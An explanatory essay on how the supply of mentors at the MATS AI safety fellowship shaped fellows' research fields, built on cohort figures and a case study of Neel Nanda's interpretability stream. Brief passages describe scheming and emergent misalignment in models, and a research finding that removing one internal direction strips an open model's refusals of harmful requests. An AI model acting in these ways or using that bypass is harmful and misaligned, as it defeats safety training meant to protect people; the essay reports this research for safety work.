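# How the supply of mentors shapes what AI safety fellows work on

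## How does a fellowship decide what its fellows work on?

An AI safety fellowship pays early-career researchers, called fellows (or "scholars" in some programmes), to spend a few months on research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Each fellow works under a more senior researcher, called a mentor. Most fellows work on something close to what their mentor already works on, so whoever chooses the mentors strongly influences which kinds of safety research gain new people.

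The account below relies only on MATS, the best-documented case. MATS, founded as ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, is a large fellowship in Berkeley and London whose staff publish long accounts of their own decisions. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that 52% of the talks at the closing symposium for that cohort (the fellows in one run of the programme) featured interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. How far the supply of mentors explains a share like that depends first on the order in which the programme makes its choices.

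### Fellows, mentors and research fields

The winter 2023-24 cohort had 63 fellows, chosen from 429 applicants. The retrospective's summary gives the number of mentors as 20, but the retrospective lists 23 names. Almost half of the fellows were students. About 28% had a PhD or were working towards one, while 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college. Fellows received $4,800 a month and did research in Berkeley for ten weeks, from January to March. Of these, 36 won places in a further phase that ran until July. MATS has since grown, announcing 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026, with a main phase of 10 to 12 weeks and funded extensions of 6 to 12 months for some fellows.

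A mentor typically meets each fellow or project team once a week, comments on drafts and answers messages in between. One group of New York University mentors in the winter cohort promised each project an hour-long meeting every week and replies within about two days. The median fellow reported 2.0 hours a week of communication with their mentor; the mean was 3.0, raised by a few very attentive mentors. Research managers on the MATS staff also held weekly check-ins with most fellows and took over some of the planning and troubleshooting that mentors would otherwise do. Two hours out of a forty-hour week leaves a mentor little time to direct daily work, so mentors probably influence what fellows study mostly through the choice of topic at the start.

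MATS sorts its mentors into "tracks", which are broad research fields. For the winter of 2024-25 it used five:

- Interpretability covers work on the internals of AI models. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a network has learned. A typical question is whether a model's internal activity can reveal that it is deceiving its user.
- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and include demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Some mentors in this field study scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.
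- Oversight and control is research on supervising AI systems, including ones whose work people struggle to check, and on limiting the harm that an untrustworthy system could do.
- Governance deals with the policies, laws and institutions that might reduce the risks.
- Agency is the most theoretical of the five. Filan and Kidd, in *MATS mentor selection*, define it as modelling ideal agents, how they interact, and how some can be aligned with others.

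MATS has since changed these divisions, and its 2026 tracks have broader names such as "Empirical" and "Theory". The older five match how MATS reported its cohorts when interpretability was so prominent.

Within a field, fellows work in streams. A stream consists of one mentor or a team of mentors and the fellows they supervise, all working on a shared research agenda. Some streams have only one fellow, but others are much larger, such as that of interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who took ten fellows that winter.

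### From mentors to places

Rocket and colleagues describe their method as "mentor-centric". In 2023-24 it had five steps. Researchers who wanted to mentor submitted a form, and the MATS executive team chose among them. The team then gave each chosen mentor a number of funded positions for fellows. Mentors picked fellows to fill those positions, and each fellow's project was decided last.

For the second step, the choice of mentors, the executive relied chiefly on six criteria:

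1. How much would this research agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI, on the margin?
2. What do experts whom MATS trusts think of the person and the agenda?
3. How much would the field learn from exploring the agenda, and could it open up a new paradigm if the field came to need one?
4. How much experience does the person have in research and in mentoring?
5. What would the person do with the time if MATS did not support them?
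6. How would supporting this mentor and their fellows shape the ideas and the talent in AI safety as a whole?

The first four concern the merits of the mentor and the agenda, while the last two concern the rest of the field. A professor with a steady flow of doctoral students, for example, scores worse on the fifth because they gain less from MATS than someone with no way to find junior collaborators. On the sixth, Rocket and colleagues worried that too many mentors with one style of research might steer the field without anyone intending it, since they estimated that the programme had about 60 fellows a cohort and the whole field had about 500 technical researchers.

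They also recognised that a mentor's value depends on who else is in the cohort. A fifth mentor on one agenda may add less than the first on another, or more if the two agendas complement each other. They said they wanted a diverse set of research bets, some of which might succeed even if others failed. But none of the six criteria sets a share for any field. The executive could weigh balance as one consideration among several, but had no target for judging when interpretability had enough.

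Money was short that winter, and MATS could not admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted. The executive therefore assigned places one at a time, each to the mentor with whom it thought another fellow would add the most value, up to the limit that mentor had set. An experienced mentor might receive four places before a less experienced one received any. But the value of each further fellow can fall as a group grows, and Rocket and colleagues point out that a first fellow for a new mentor might be worth more than an eighth for an established one. The executive based these values on its own judgement rather than on measurements.

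The mentors' limits reflect real demands on their time. In the programme's survey, 95% of mentors said an additional fellow would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from their other fellows. Most mentors received fewer places than the maximum they had asked for, some received the maximum, and two ended up above it, so the limits were slightly flexible.

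Under this rule, mentors have more influence over what fellows work on when the programme has more funding. When places are scarce, the executive decides who gets them and can favour a neglected field. With more money, as Rocket and colleagues expected of future cohorts, many more mentors would reach their limits. The number of fellows in each field would then depend on how many its mentors were willing to take, unless the executive had been strict at the earlier step.

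### Why the mix is largely settled before anyone applies

The agenda mix of a cohort is the share of its fellows who work in each research field. If fellows work in their mentor's field, the share for interpretability is the number of places that interpretability mentors have, divided by the total number of places. For example, a cohort of 20 places might have two interpretability mentors with five places each and five mentors in other fields with two each. Half of the fellows would then work on interpretability, though only two of the seven mentors do. Anyone with the list of mentors and places could work this out before reading any applications. Filan and Kidd use the same method to describe a later cohort, classing each fellow by the mentor's track.

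Applicants choose which mentors to apply to. For winter 2024-25, MATS let them apply to as many mentors as they liked, and anyone accepted by several could generally choose between them. But when a strong applicant turns down an interpretability mentor for an evaluations mentor, the interpretability mentor can offer the place to the next person on the list, so it remains a place for interpretability work.

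Acceptance rates also suggest that places did not follow demand. In the winter of 2023-24, they ranged from 2.6% for the most selective MATS mentor to 33% for the least. If MATS had given out places in proportion to applications, the rates would have been much closer together. This is only rough evidence, because some of the spread may come from mentors having different standards, and many people applied to more than one mentor.

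Mentors also tested applicants on the mentor's own subject. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. David Dalrymple, whose stream concerned mathematical guarantees of safety, asked for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system (a mathematical model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance). Applicants who got through had shown some skill in the mentor's field and a willingness to spend time on it, and were unlikely to arrive hoping to work on something else.

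Mentors' decisions can still change the mix a little after places are assigned. In 2024-25, some mentors accepted fewer fellows than MATS had offered them. Staff gave the spare places to other mentors and added mentors from a waiting list. The final cohort had 77 fellows, against a target of 80.

### Who chooses the project

A fellow's place determines the stream, and usually the field, but not the specific project. MATS surveyed how much say mentors had over projects in 2023-24. Most often, the mentor shaped the fellow's research without either side dictating it. Some mentors had more control, and assigned a topic or offered a list to choose from. Halfway through the ten weeks, every fellow had to explain in a written research plan which threat the work addressed and how the project would help against it.

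Stream descriptions for summer 2026 differ in how much choice they give fellows. In one stream, which builds tests of how well AI systems defend computer networks, the mentors set the direction and the fellows choose the tactics. A mentor in AI control proposes several projects and is open to other ideas. In a stream on the theory of agents, mentor and fellow discuss the mentor's current research and try to agree on a topic by the second week. One mentor listed on MATS's *AI Evaluations* page warns applicants that he is "pretty low-touch" and expects them to carry out projects fairly independently.

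The New York University mentors let fellows propose their own projects in 2023-24, as long as the proposals fitted a mentor's interests. Fellows in an interpretability stream could therefore have considerable choice over which model to study or which method to try, and still all be counted as interpretability researchers in the cohort's totals. Mentors could determine which field fellows work in almost completely, even if they mostly shape projects and seldom impose them.

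The large joint stream that MATS ran in 2026, which it called the "megastream", is a partial exception. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organisations pitched projects at the start of the programme, on subjects including control, oversight, model internals and security. Fellows had about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences, and they received an assignment in the second week. A fellow's field could so stay open until after the programme had begun, although the options were still limited to projects that the participating researchers wanted to supervise.

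### Why MATS starts with mentors

Rocket and colleagues give two reasons for their order of work. The main one is that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their research projects. A programme's staff cannot assess candidates for a proof-heavy theory project and an engineering-heavy evaluation equally well, and a mentor who will spend ten weeks with someone has a strong reason to choose carefully. Filan and Kidd later described a longer "chain of trust", in which outside advisers help select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select projects. This lets MATS make reasonable choices in areas of research its own staff do not know well.

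This is a good argument for letting mentors choose their fellows, but it has much less to do with how many mentors or places each field should get. A programme could limit interpretability to ten places and still let interpretability mentors fill them as they do now.

The second reason is relevant to the mix. The number of fellows MATS can support depends on how much money it raises, which depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about the particular mentors. If MATS divided its budget by field in advance, it might raise less than it would by presenting a list of mentors funders admire, and it would then have fewer places to divide among the fields.

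A programme could instead start with a list of problems, decide how much work each problem or field deserves, look for people able to supervise that work, and only then recruit fellows. This is priority-driven allocation. Under supply-driven allocation, places follow the available mentors and the number of fellows they want. The two methods can produce the same cohort if good mentors happen to be plentiful in the right fields. The cohorts differ when a field that the programme values has nobody to supervise it. A priority-driven programme then has to keep searching, train new mentors, or leave the places empty, while a supply-driven one gives the places to the next good mentor in another field.

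MATS in 2023-24 stood between the two, though closer to the second. Its first, third and sixth criteria allowed staff to consider research priorities when choosing mentors, and staff had approached some governance researchers directly instead of waiting for them to apply. But Rocket and colleagues also describe a "greedy" approach, which puts the next cohort ahead of later ones. They thought they were unlikely to save significant funds for a future programme when the money could pay for one more fellow now, because even the applicants they narrowly rejected were generally talented. Under that policy, money that could not be used this winter in a field short of mentors would probably go to a mentor in a field with more of them.

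## Who were the mentors with large groups, and what did their fellows study?

Neel Nanda had ten fellows in the winter 2023-24 cohort, while the other mentors averaged between two and three each. He has also discussed his methods at length in interviews, so his stream is the best place to see how a large group works.

Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, did three internships in AI safety and became one of the first members of the interpretability team at Anthropic, an AI company. In February 2023, AXRP (2023), a research podcast, introduced him as an independent researcher about to join Google DeepMind. A few months after he arrived, the leader of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stepped down and Nanda took over. He told this story to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in September 2025, when he was 26 and had no further degree. He credited his rise mostly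 to luck and timing, because someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced people. His fellows have included doctoral students and postdocs.

### Choosing fellows in two stages

Most mentors in winter 2023-24 picked their fellows straight from the application round. Nanda used that round to pick people for a month of remote training, then picked his fellows from the trainees.

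For places starting in early 2026, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on a mechanistic interpretability problem of their choice, then send him a write-up and a short summary. He wanted to see them form a hypothesis, gather evidence for and against it, and explain the result clearly. They could use AI models for coding and writing. They did not need experience in the field, and five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had started with very little.

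Rocket and colleagues describe the training that 30 people did in November and December 2023. For the first three weeks, Nanda did research live in front of the trainees, lectured on the main techniques and brainstormed open problems. Trainees programmed in pairs, read well-known interpretability papers in groups and debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all. They spent the last two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose his ten fellows mainly on their work in the sprint, and the successful pairs continued their sprint projects in Berkeley.

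Another 14 people audited the training, knowing that they could not go on to Berkeley. (The numbers are a little uncertain. Rocket and colleagues also count 24 trainees with a stipend of $4,800 and 15 without one, which makes 39 people, not 44.)

The plan for early 2026 was similar, with about 32 trainees and about eight places. Nanda told applicants to expect three weeks of unstructured, part-time learning, followed by a full-time sprint. The eight people selected would then spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, and each pair would write a paper.

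His group has therefore stayed about the same size. He had nine fellows in the summer of 2023, ten that winter and eight in summer 2025. In August 2025 he listed the backgrounds of 33 people from his four most recent cohorts, or about eight per cohort. The total number of fellows he has mentored has grown because he has kept returning as a mentor. 80,000 Hours put the total at about 50 in 2025, and a year later MATS's *Neel Nanda* page put it at about 60, though the short biography on the same page still gives about 50 alumni.

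These totals leave out some of the people he helped. In summer 2025, eight to ten people who did only the remote phase, about as many as he had fellows, wrote papers with his help based on their sprint projects. Five people from the remote phase also found places with other MATS mentors as a result of taking part. The training therefore produced more interpretability research than his number of fellows suggests, and gave other mentors fellows who had already practised research under supervision.

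### How one person supervised so many

Nanda attributes the size of his group partly to how little of his time each project needs. When he recorded The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, he was supervising nine fellows in the evenings, on top of his job. He said that about two hours a week of his time per project was enough for good research, because most of his fellows could carry out the work without much help. He suggested experiments, helped when a project got stuck and kept people motivated.

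He has since described this as a difference between two kinds of skill. Most of the hours in a project go to running experiments and writing code, which a capable fellow can do. Judging which problem to choose, or when to abandon one, takes years to learn but can be done in minutes. An experienced researcher can therefore guide several projects in the time it would take to carry out one.

Working in pairs further reduces the time a mentor spends per fellow. By 2025 Nanda was offering each pair a 90-minute weekly meeting, plus some help by message. At that rate, eight fellows would need six hours of meetings a week instead of the twelve needed to meet each one separately. His accounts support this explanation well, because he consistently counts his time by project or by pair. The drawback is that each fellow shares the mentor's attention with a partner.

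Choosing in two stages also lets Nanda judge how well people work without him, since by the end of the sprint he has watched them do two weeks of research. This fits his warnings to applicants that he expects fellows to work independently and can be blunt. Fellows also arrive in Berkeley with a project under way. But the remote phase takes time too, and it is unclear whether the arrangement saves him any overall. He has limited the time he spends by reusing material. In 2023, participants spent much of the first month working through his public guide to the field, and he also posts recordings of himself doing research. By 2025 he had compiled a large file of papers and code documentation that applicants could give to an AI model and ask it questions about.

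Research managers are a weaker explanation for the large groups. MATS first tried them in autumn 2023 with the fellows of Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. One manager met all of Perez's fellows every week and sent him a report on their progress and problems. Perez said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. When MATS extended the arrangement that winter, the median mentor reported gaining four productive hours from it. Research managers may have made large groups easier to keep up, but Nanda already had nine fellows in the summer before the trial, when fellows could get coaching from MATS staff but those staff did not usually meet with mentors.

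Experienced fellows might also reduce a mentor's workload by helping newer ones. Nanda has had beginners in his stream alongside people with several strong papers, and trainees do small projects together before the sprint. He also told 80,000 Hours that people who have been in a field for only a few months can often mentor a newcomer well, but he was advising people on whom to email for help, not describing his stream. In another stream in winter 2023-24, a fellow with a rather distant mentor reported getting enough guidance from another fellow and a research manager. This kind of help clearly happens at MATS, but there is little evidence of how much Nanda's capacity depends on it.

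A mentor's temperament probably matters a great deal. Nanda told The Inside View in 2023 that he could see nine mentees in his evenings, and enjoy it, because he was very extroverted. The interviewer had heard that one-hour calls with him tended to last two. Nanda also thought mentoring was good for his career, since it taught him to lead a team and he hoped to do more of that at DeepMind. He didn't know how much longer he would have time to mentor alongside his job, but hoped to manage at least one more cohort. MATS was still advertising his stream three years later.

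Other mentors in any subject could copy the pairs, the sprint and the reusable training material, but they would need problems on which a newcomer can make visible progress in 12 hours. Some kinds of safety research have more of these problems than others. A programme also cannot easily make mentors want to spend their evenings supervising.

### How his fellows' topics changed

Nanda has several chances to influence what his fellows study before each pair starts its main project, although he doesn't assign topics. Applicants choose their own problem within mechanistic interpretability, and he gives them a long list of problems that currently interest him. In 2025 he said he was open to any application that showed strong research skill, but would be more excited about those that matched his interests. Trainees then learn from papers and techniques he has picked.

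His early research tried to work out exactly how small networks work. In one project, he studied a network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock, where the total starts again from zero after a fixed point. He found that the network treated the numbers as rotations around a circle and combined them to get the answer. The project also addressed the puzzle of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite abruptly, learns to solve new ones.

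One of the first papers by one of Nanda's fellows grew out of this. Nanda had been unable to explain how networks learned a related task, combining different ways of reordering five objects. He mentioned the problem at a party, where two people suggested which branch of mathematics might be involved. The fellow then worked on it with Nanda and another researcher, Lawrence Chan. In their paper, on what they called a toy model of universality, they examined whether networks trained on the same task always learn the same algorithm. They found that networks used a limited set of algorithms, but which ones they used varied between training runs. By the time of the interview, other researchers had challenged the paper's account of the algorithm. Nanda had not yet read the challenge properly, but accepted that he and his co-authors might have been wrong.

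The Inside View's interviewer also recalled meeting an earlier mentee who was working with Nanda on superposition, the idea that a language model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Nanda worked on *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a paper from this period that studied superposition in real language models, partly by looking at how they recognise compound terms such as "social security".

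Superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret, and the next group of projects used sparse autoencoders, which are intended to get around this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the internal activity of the model they want to study. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and represents the model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few of them. If the training works, many of the patterns correspond to something a person can name. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it, which produced a version of its Claude model that kept bringing up the bridge.

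By the winter of 2023-24, Nanda was teaching sparse autoencoders in his training phase, and several of his fellows went on to publish work on them:

- One paper used them to study why models make up facts, and found that a model can internally "recognise" the people and things it knows facts about.
- Another introduced transcoders, a related tool that imitates the calculation in one part of a model. Nanda says it came out nine months before Anthropic's better-known work on the same idea.
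- Others examined basic flaws in sparse autoencoders and then, in his view, mostly fixed them.

Since mid-2024, Nanda has become more pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering large models. He now prefers work that studies how a model behaves at a higher level or uses interpretability to solve a practical safety problem. He still thinks sparse autoencoders are useful, but in 2025 he warned applicants that it is easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would work as well or better.

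Fellows in summer 2025 worked on topics that fit the new direction. Some studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, like writing flawed code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis. Others looked for new ways to interpret models that reason at length before they answer. His fellows have also used interpretability to prevent emergent misalignment without changing the training data.

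Nanda's fellows may also have influenced him. In 2024, they showed that removing a single pattern, or direction, from a model's internal activity could stop it from refusing harmful requests. This gave anyone with a copy of an openly available model an easy way around its safety training, and Nanda says it led to projects at several AI companies, including work at Meta on a fix. The method was simple and the result practical, a combination he came to favour. Fellows' work on the flaws of sparse autoencoders could also have contributed to his caution about them, though this is only a guess based on the order of events.

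The change also affects what it means to count his fellows as interpretability researchers. In June 2026, MATS's *Neel Nanda* page placed him under interpretability alone. By September, MATS had added AI control and monitoring without changing its description of his research. That description includes reading and editing the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which does not require looking at the model's internals. A fellow in his stream in 2026 might do work that MATS would have put under a different heading in 2023, and totals by field can hide this kind of change.

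### Other mentors with many fellows

Evan Hubinger was the first MATS mentor, before Nanda joined. Nanda recalled in The Inside View that Hubinger was happy to take seven fellows and set aside his Fridays for them. In a comment on the winter retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, Ryan Kidd of MATS described the research Hubinger supervised there as evaluations of whether models are aligned. The programme therefore had a large group from the start, under a mentor who was not mainly known for interpretability.

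The range of research is clearer in the summer 2023 cohort. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports 60 fellows and 15 mentors, an average of four fellows per mentor. Besides Nanda and Hubinger, the mentors included Perez, Owain Evans, John Wentworth, Alex Turner and Lee Sharkey. Perez ran experiments on language models, and Kidd listed Evans's MATS work under evaluations of what models can do. Wentworth is a theorist whose work is closest to the agency field. Turner is best known for changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal activity, which overlaps with interpretability, though MATS counted such work separately from mechanistic interpretability. Of these five, only Sharkey clearly worked on mechanistic interpretability, as Nanda did.

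The retrospective gives totals for the cohort but not the size of each of these mentors' groups. If all nine of Nanda's fellows were part of the cohort, the other 14 mentors had 51 fellows between them, an average of about 3.6 each. That average doesn't show whether any of the others had eight or nine.

The results for that cohort also suggest that one very large interpretability group is not enough to make the field dominant. About a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and only about a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. The following winter, the mechanistic branch featured in 37% of the talks, although Nanda's group had grown by only one, from nine to ten. (The comparison is rough, because a project could fall under several headings in the summer figures, and not every fellow presented.)

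Other changes among the mentors therefore matter as much as the size of his group. Nine of the 15 summer mentors, including Perez, Evans and Wentworth, were missing from the winter list, while Sharkey, Turner and Nanda returned. MATS also added 16 new mentors that winter, some of them in interpretability. A field's share of fellows can rise when mentors in other fields leave, even if none of its own mentors takes on a larger group.

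Sharkey's stream also shows how different two interpretability mentors can be. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page, Sharkey, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, still aims to reverse-engineer networks. He helped develop sparse autoencoders but came to see several problems with them. His team's newer method, stochastic parameter decomposition, breaks down a network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, instead of its activity as it runs. He wants fellows' projects to build on this method or at least draw on the ideas behind it. He does not assign topics, because he thinks people do better research when they care about the direction, so he and each fellow talk until they agree on one. Nanda responded to some of the same difficulties by moving towards practical problems, so a fellow's choice between the two mentors could make a large difference to their research.

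### Where former fellows went

If fellows stay in their mentor's field and later take on fellows of their own, a large group today could increase that field's supply of mentors a few years later. The closest example in Nanda's stream is Arthur Conmy, who was a fellow in 2023 and two years later was running the applied interpretability team in the part of DeepMind that Nanda leads. He had stayed in Nanda's field and moved into the more practical kind of work that Nanda had come to prefer.

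However, Conmy had already published interpretability research before Nanda supervised him, including a paper for which Nanda said he could claim no credit. The stream may have improved his work and helped him get the job at DeepMind, but it did not bring him into the field. The five summer 2025 fellows who arrived with little experience of interpretability would be a better test. If they are still in the field in a few years, that will be stronger evidence that the stream brought them into it.

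By August 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 people, and he counted seven who were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. Two others led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. These figures don't cover most of the 50, some of whom may do interpretability research at universities or smaller organisations. In the comments on the winter retrospective, Nanda said that fellows "often but not always" want to continue in the field they worked on at MATS. Kidd had a similar impression, but thought the demanding selection process might explain it.

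Some former MATS fellows have changed direction. Kidd mentions Peter Barnett, who worked on the theory of agents and later moved to technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that was itself shifting towards policy. His employer's priorities seem to have mattered at least as much as his earlier training.

Mentoring for MATS can also lead people to take on more junior researchers elsewhere. In an anonymous survey, one mentor from the winter 2023-24 cohort expected to take two or three interns at another organisation the following summer, and thought that without MATS they might have felt confident enough to take only one or two. They estimated that MATS had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months. Giving a newer mentor one or two fellows can therefore increase the supply of supervision in that mentor's field well before those fellows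 are ready to mentor.

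## How much of interpretability's share came from mentor supply rather than applicants' wishes?

MATS published three easily confused figures for interpretability in winter 2023-24. The retrospective by Rocket and colleagues reports that 52% of the closing talks featured interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. In a comment under the retrospective, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that 44% of the fellows' research was on interpretability.

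Kidd's 44%, or about 28 of the 63 fellows, is the best measure of interpretability's share because it describes what the fellows worked on rather than what came up in their talks. He put another 18% of the cohort in evaluations and demonstrations, 17% in oversight and control, 8% in the theory of agents and 3% in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as specified. These shares add up to 90%, which suggests that he counted each fellow once. The remaining 10% may cover smaller subjects such as cooperation between AI systems.

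A ten-minute talk could cover more than one subject. If a fellow working in oversight tested a method by looking at a model's internals, the talk could count towards the 52%. The 37% is lower because it leaves out work on model internals that does not try to reverse-engineer a network's algorithms. Neither percentage can be converted exactly into a number of fellows, because project partners may have given a joint talk.

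### Counting the interpretability mentors

A field can have many fellows because it has many mentors or because its mentors take large groups. A simple formula separates the two:

**share of fellows = share of mentors × (mean group size in the field ÷ mean group size overall)**

The number of fellows in a field is, by definition, the number of its mentors times their average group size. A field with a quarter of all mentors, and groups twice the average size across all fields, therefore has half the fellows.

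For winter 2023-24, the retrospective lists 23 mentors, or a mean of 2.7 fellows each, but its summary gives 20 mentors, which would make the mean about 3.2. The summary may have counted the four New York University researchers, who shared a stream, as one mentor. That would account for the difference, but MATS does not explain it. The calculations below use the list of 23.

How many of the 23 worked on interpretability depends on the definition. A narrow definition covers six, whose main aim was to explain what networks learn. Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on reverse-engineering networks. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet studied how structure forms inside a network during training. Jessica Rumbelow asked her applicants how much they could learn about a model's training data from its responses alone.

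A broad definition adds four people who worked with the internals of models for other reasons. Alex Turner and Andy Zou changed how models behave by altering their internal activity. Erik Jenner appears on MATS's *Concept-Based Interpretability* page, which covers finding high-level concepts, such as goals, inside a model and perhaps removing them. MATS listed Stephen Casper under interpretability the following summer.

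One MATS mentor, commenting under the retrospective, counted about eight interpretability mentors in the winter cohort, which is between the counts from the two definitions. Other people might classify one or two mentors differently. The table shows what each count implies if all 28 interpretability fellows worked with the mentors it includes.

| Count | Interpretability mentors | Share of the 23 mentors | Fellows per interpretability mentor | Compared with the overall mean |
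|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 6 | 26% | 4.7 | 1.7 times |
| The mentor's comment | 8 | 35% | 3.5 | 1.3 times |
| Broad | 10 | 43% | 2.8 | about the same |

On the narrow count, large groups seem to matter a great deal, but that count probably leaves out mentors whose fellows are among the 28. The mentor who counted eight also noted that everyone on MATS's interpretability list for summer 2024 at least worked on model internals, though several were not interpretability researchers in a narrow sense. If Kidd used the same category for the winter cohort, his 44% should be compared with the broad count. In that case, interpretability had 43% of the mentors and 44% of the fellows, so the number of mentors accounts for almost all of interpretability's share.

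Group sizes in interpretability were uneven. On the broad count, Nanda had ten fellows, while the other nine interpretability mentors had about 18 between them, or two each. The 13 mentors in other fields had about 35, or 2.7 each. Nanda's group raised interpretability's average to about the same level.

### If Nanda had taken three fellows

If Nanda had taken three fellows, an ordinary number for a mentor that winter, and the other seven places had gone to other fields, interpretability would have had 21 of the 63 fellows, or 33%. If he had taken none and all ten places had gone to other fields, it would have had 18, or 29%.

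If Nanda had taken three fellows, interpretability would still have been the largest field, even if all seven spare places had gone to evaluations. Without him, evaluations could have overtaken interpretability by receiving seven or eight of the ten spare places.

These figures assume that other fields would have used the seven places. They probably could have, since most mentors received fewer fellows than they requested. But the MATS executive had no quota for any field and might have given some of the places to other interpretability mentors. If it had divided them in the same proportions as the fellows it gave everyone except Nanda, the share would have been 37%. Some donors may also have given money because Nanda was a mentor, so without him the seven places might not have existed. Interpretability would then have had 21 of 56 fellows, or about 38%.

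The unusual size of Nanda's group therefore added between 7 and 11 percentage points to interpretability's share. Together, the other interpretability mentors added more. If Nanda had kept his ten fellows and every other interpretability place had gone to other fields, the share would have fallen to 16%. Each of those mentors had a much smaller effect individually, since moving a typical mentor's two fellows to other fields would have reduced the share by only three points.

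A programme that wanted less interpretability could therefore have cut the field's share substantially by limiting one mentor's group. MATS intended to reduce the share to 35% for summer 2024. It would have reached that figure in the winter, without removing any mentor, if Nanda had taken three fellows instead of ten and the other seven places had gone to other fields.

### How the list of mentors changed

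Nanda's group does not account for interpretability's large growth between summer 2023 and the following winter. If all nine of his summer fellows were in the official cohort, his group's share of the cohort barely changed, from 15% to 16%. By MATS's figures, mechanistic interpretability rose from about a fifth of the summer projects to 37% of the winter talks, while evaluations and demonstrations fell from about a third of the projects to 18% of the research. Projects, talks and fellows are different units, but the change is so large that the difference in counting probably doesn't explain it.

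The list of mentors changed much more than Nanda's group did. Of the 15 summer mentors, only Nanda and Sharkey count as interpretability mentors under the narrow definition, and the broad one adds Turner. All three returned in the winter. The nine mentors who left worked mainly on other subjects. Of the 16 newcomers, four meet the narrow definition and seven meet the broad one.

MATS was still changing its list of mentors after it had invited applications. The announcement, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, named 17 mentors. A fuller version, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24!*, named 22, and the retrospective gives a final count of 23.

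| List of mentors | Total | Interpretability, narrow | Interpretability, broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 (20%) |
| Winter 2023-24, first announcement | 17 | 3 (18%) | 6 (35%) |
| Winter 2023-24, fuller announcement | 22 | 5 (23%) | 8 (36%) |
| Winter 2023-24, final | 23 | 6 (26%) | 10 (43%) |

Interpretability's share of the mentors doubled in about six months under either definition. Mechanistic interpretability's share of the research grew by a similar amount, as far as the summer projects and winter talks can be compared. This is the best evidence that the supply of mentors drove the change.

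The mentor list changed in the last step of the table. Both announcements included Owain Evans, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris, but none of them was a mentor in the final cohort. Evans and Perez had mentored in the summer, when evaluations were the largest subject, and Shlegeris works on AI control. Four people who were in neither announcement joined the final list, including Rumbelow and Zou, who both count as interpretability mentors under the broad definition.

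If Evans, Perez and Shlegeris had each taken a group of average size, and the rest of the cohort had stayed the same, there would have been about eight more fellows outside interpretability, and interpretability's share would have been about 39% instead of 44%. Their absence may therefore have raised that share by about five points, even though no interpretability mentor gained a fellow as a result.

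MATS does not say why the three dropped out. A mentor can withdraw because too few good people apply, which would make the applicants partly responsible, but that seems unlikely for three well-known researchers. They may have been busy or had a better offer. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running two programmes of its own that winter, and some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for another programme.

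MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, according to a comment in the discussion *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, compared with 27% of applicants for winter 2026. For summer 2023 it rejected only about two. When a programme accepts nearly everyone who offers to mentor, its mix of research agendas depends heavily on who offers.

For a change in what applicants wanted to explain the same growth, their interest in interpretability would have had to rise very quickly, because the pool was about the same size in both rounds, with 461 applicants for the summer and 429 for the winter. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in October 2023, a few weeks before applications closed, could plausibly have caused such a rise. The paper used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful patterns in a small language model. It excited many people in the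 field, and Nanda put it on his trainees' reading list. But it could have attracted mentors to interpretability just as easily as applicants, and MATS announced several of the new interpretability mentors before the applications came in.

### Did applicants want interpretability anyway?

Some people were clearly keen to work on interpretability, and none of this means that MATS pushed reluctant people into it. Fourteen people audited Nanda's remote training that winter even though they could not win a place in Berkeley. Giving up several weeks is better evidence of interest than ticking a box on a form. But as far as MATS knows, none of the auditors completed the research sprint at the end, so their commitment had limits. They had also been attracted by a well-known interpretability mentor, so their interest is weak evidence of what other applicants wanted.

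Some fellows had probably chosen a subject before they arrived. MATS asked the cohort what they would most likely have done that winter without the programme. In response, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said alignment research with a mentor. One fellow expected to have done similar research with less supervision. MATS did not ask which field these people would have worked in, but their answers show that many of them did not depend on the programme for something to work on.

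More direct evidence came in 2024, when Kidd collected the research interests of 1,331 fellowship applicants and 54 potential mentors for the summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 cohorts. Interpretability attracted the most interest in both groups. It also led among people offering to mentor in winter 2024-25, for whom *MATS mentor selection* gives 24 in interpretability, 18 in oversight and control and 14 in evaluations. Since interpretability was so popular with applicants, it is hard to argue that they would have avoided it if given a free choice. But because it also led among potential mentors, we would expect the same result whether applicants or mentors were driving the mix of research.

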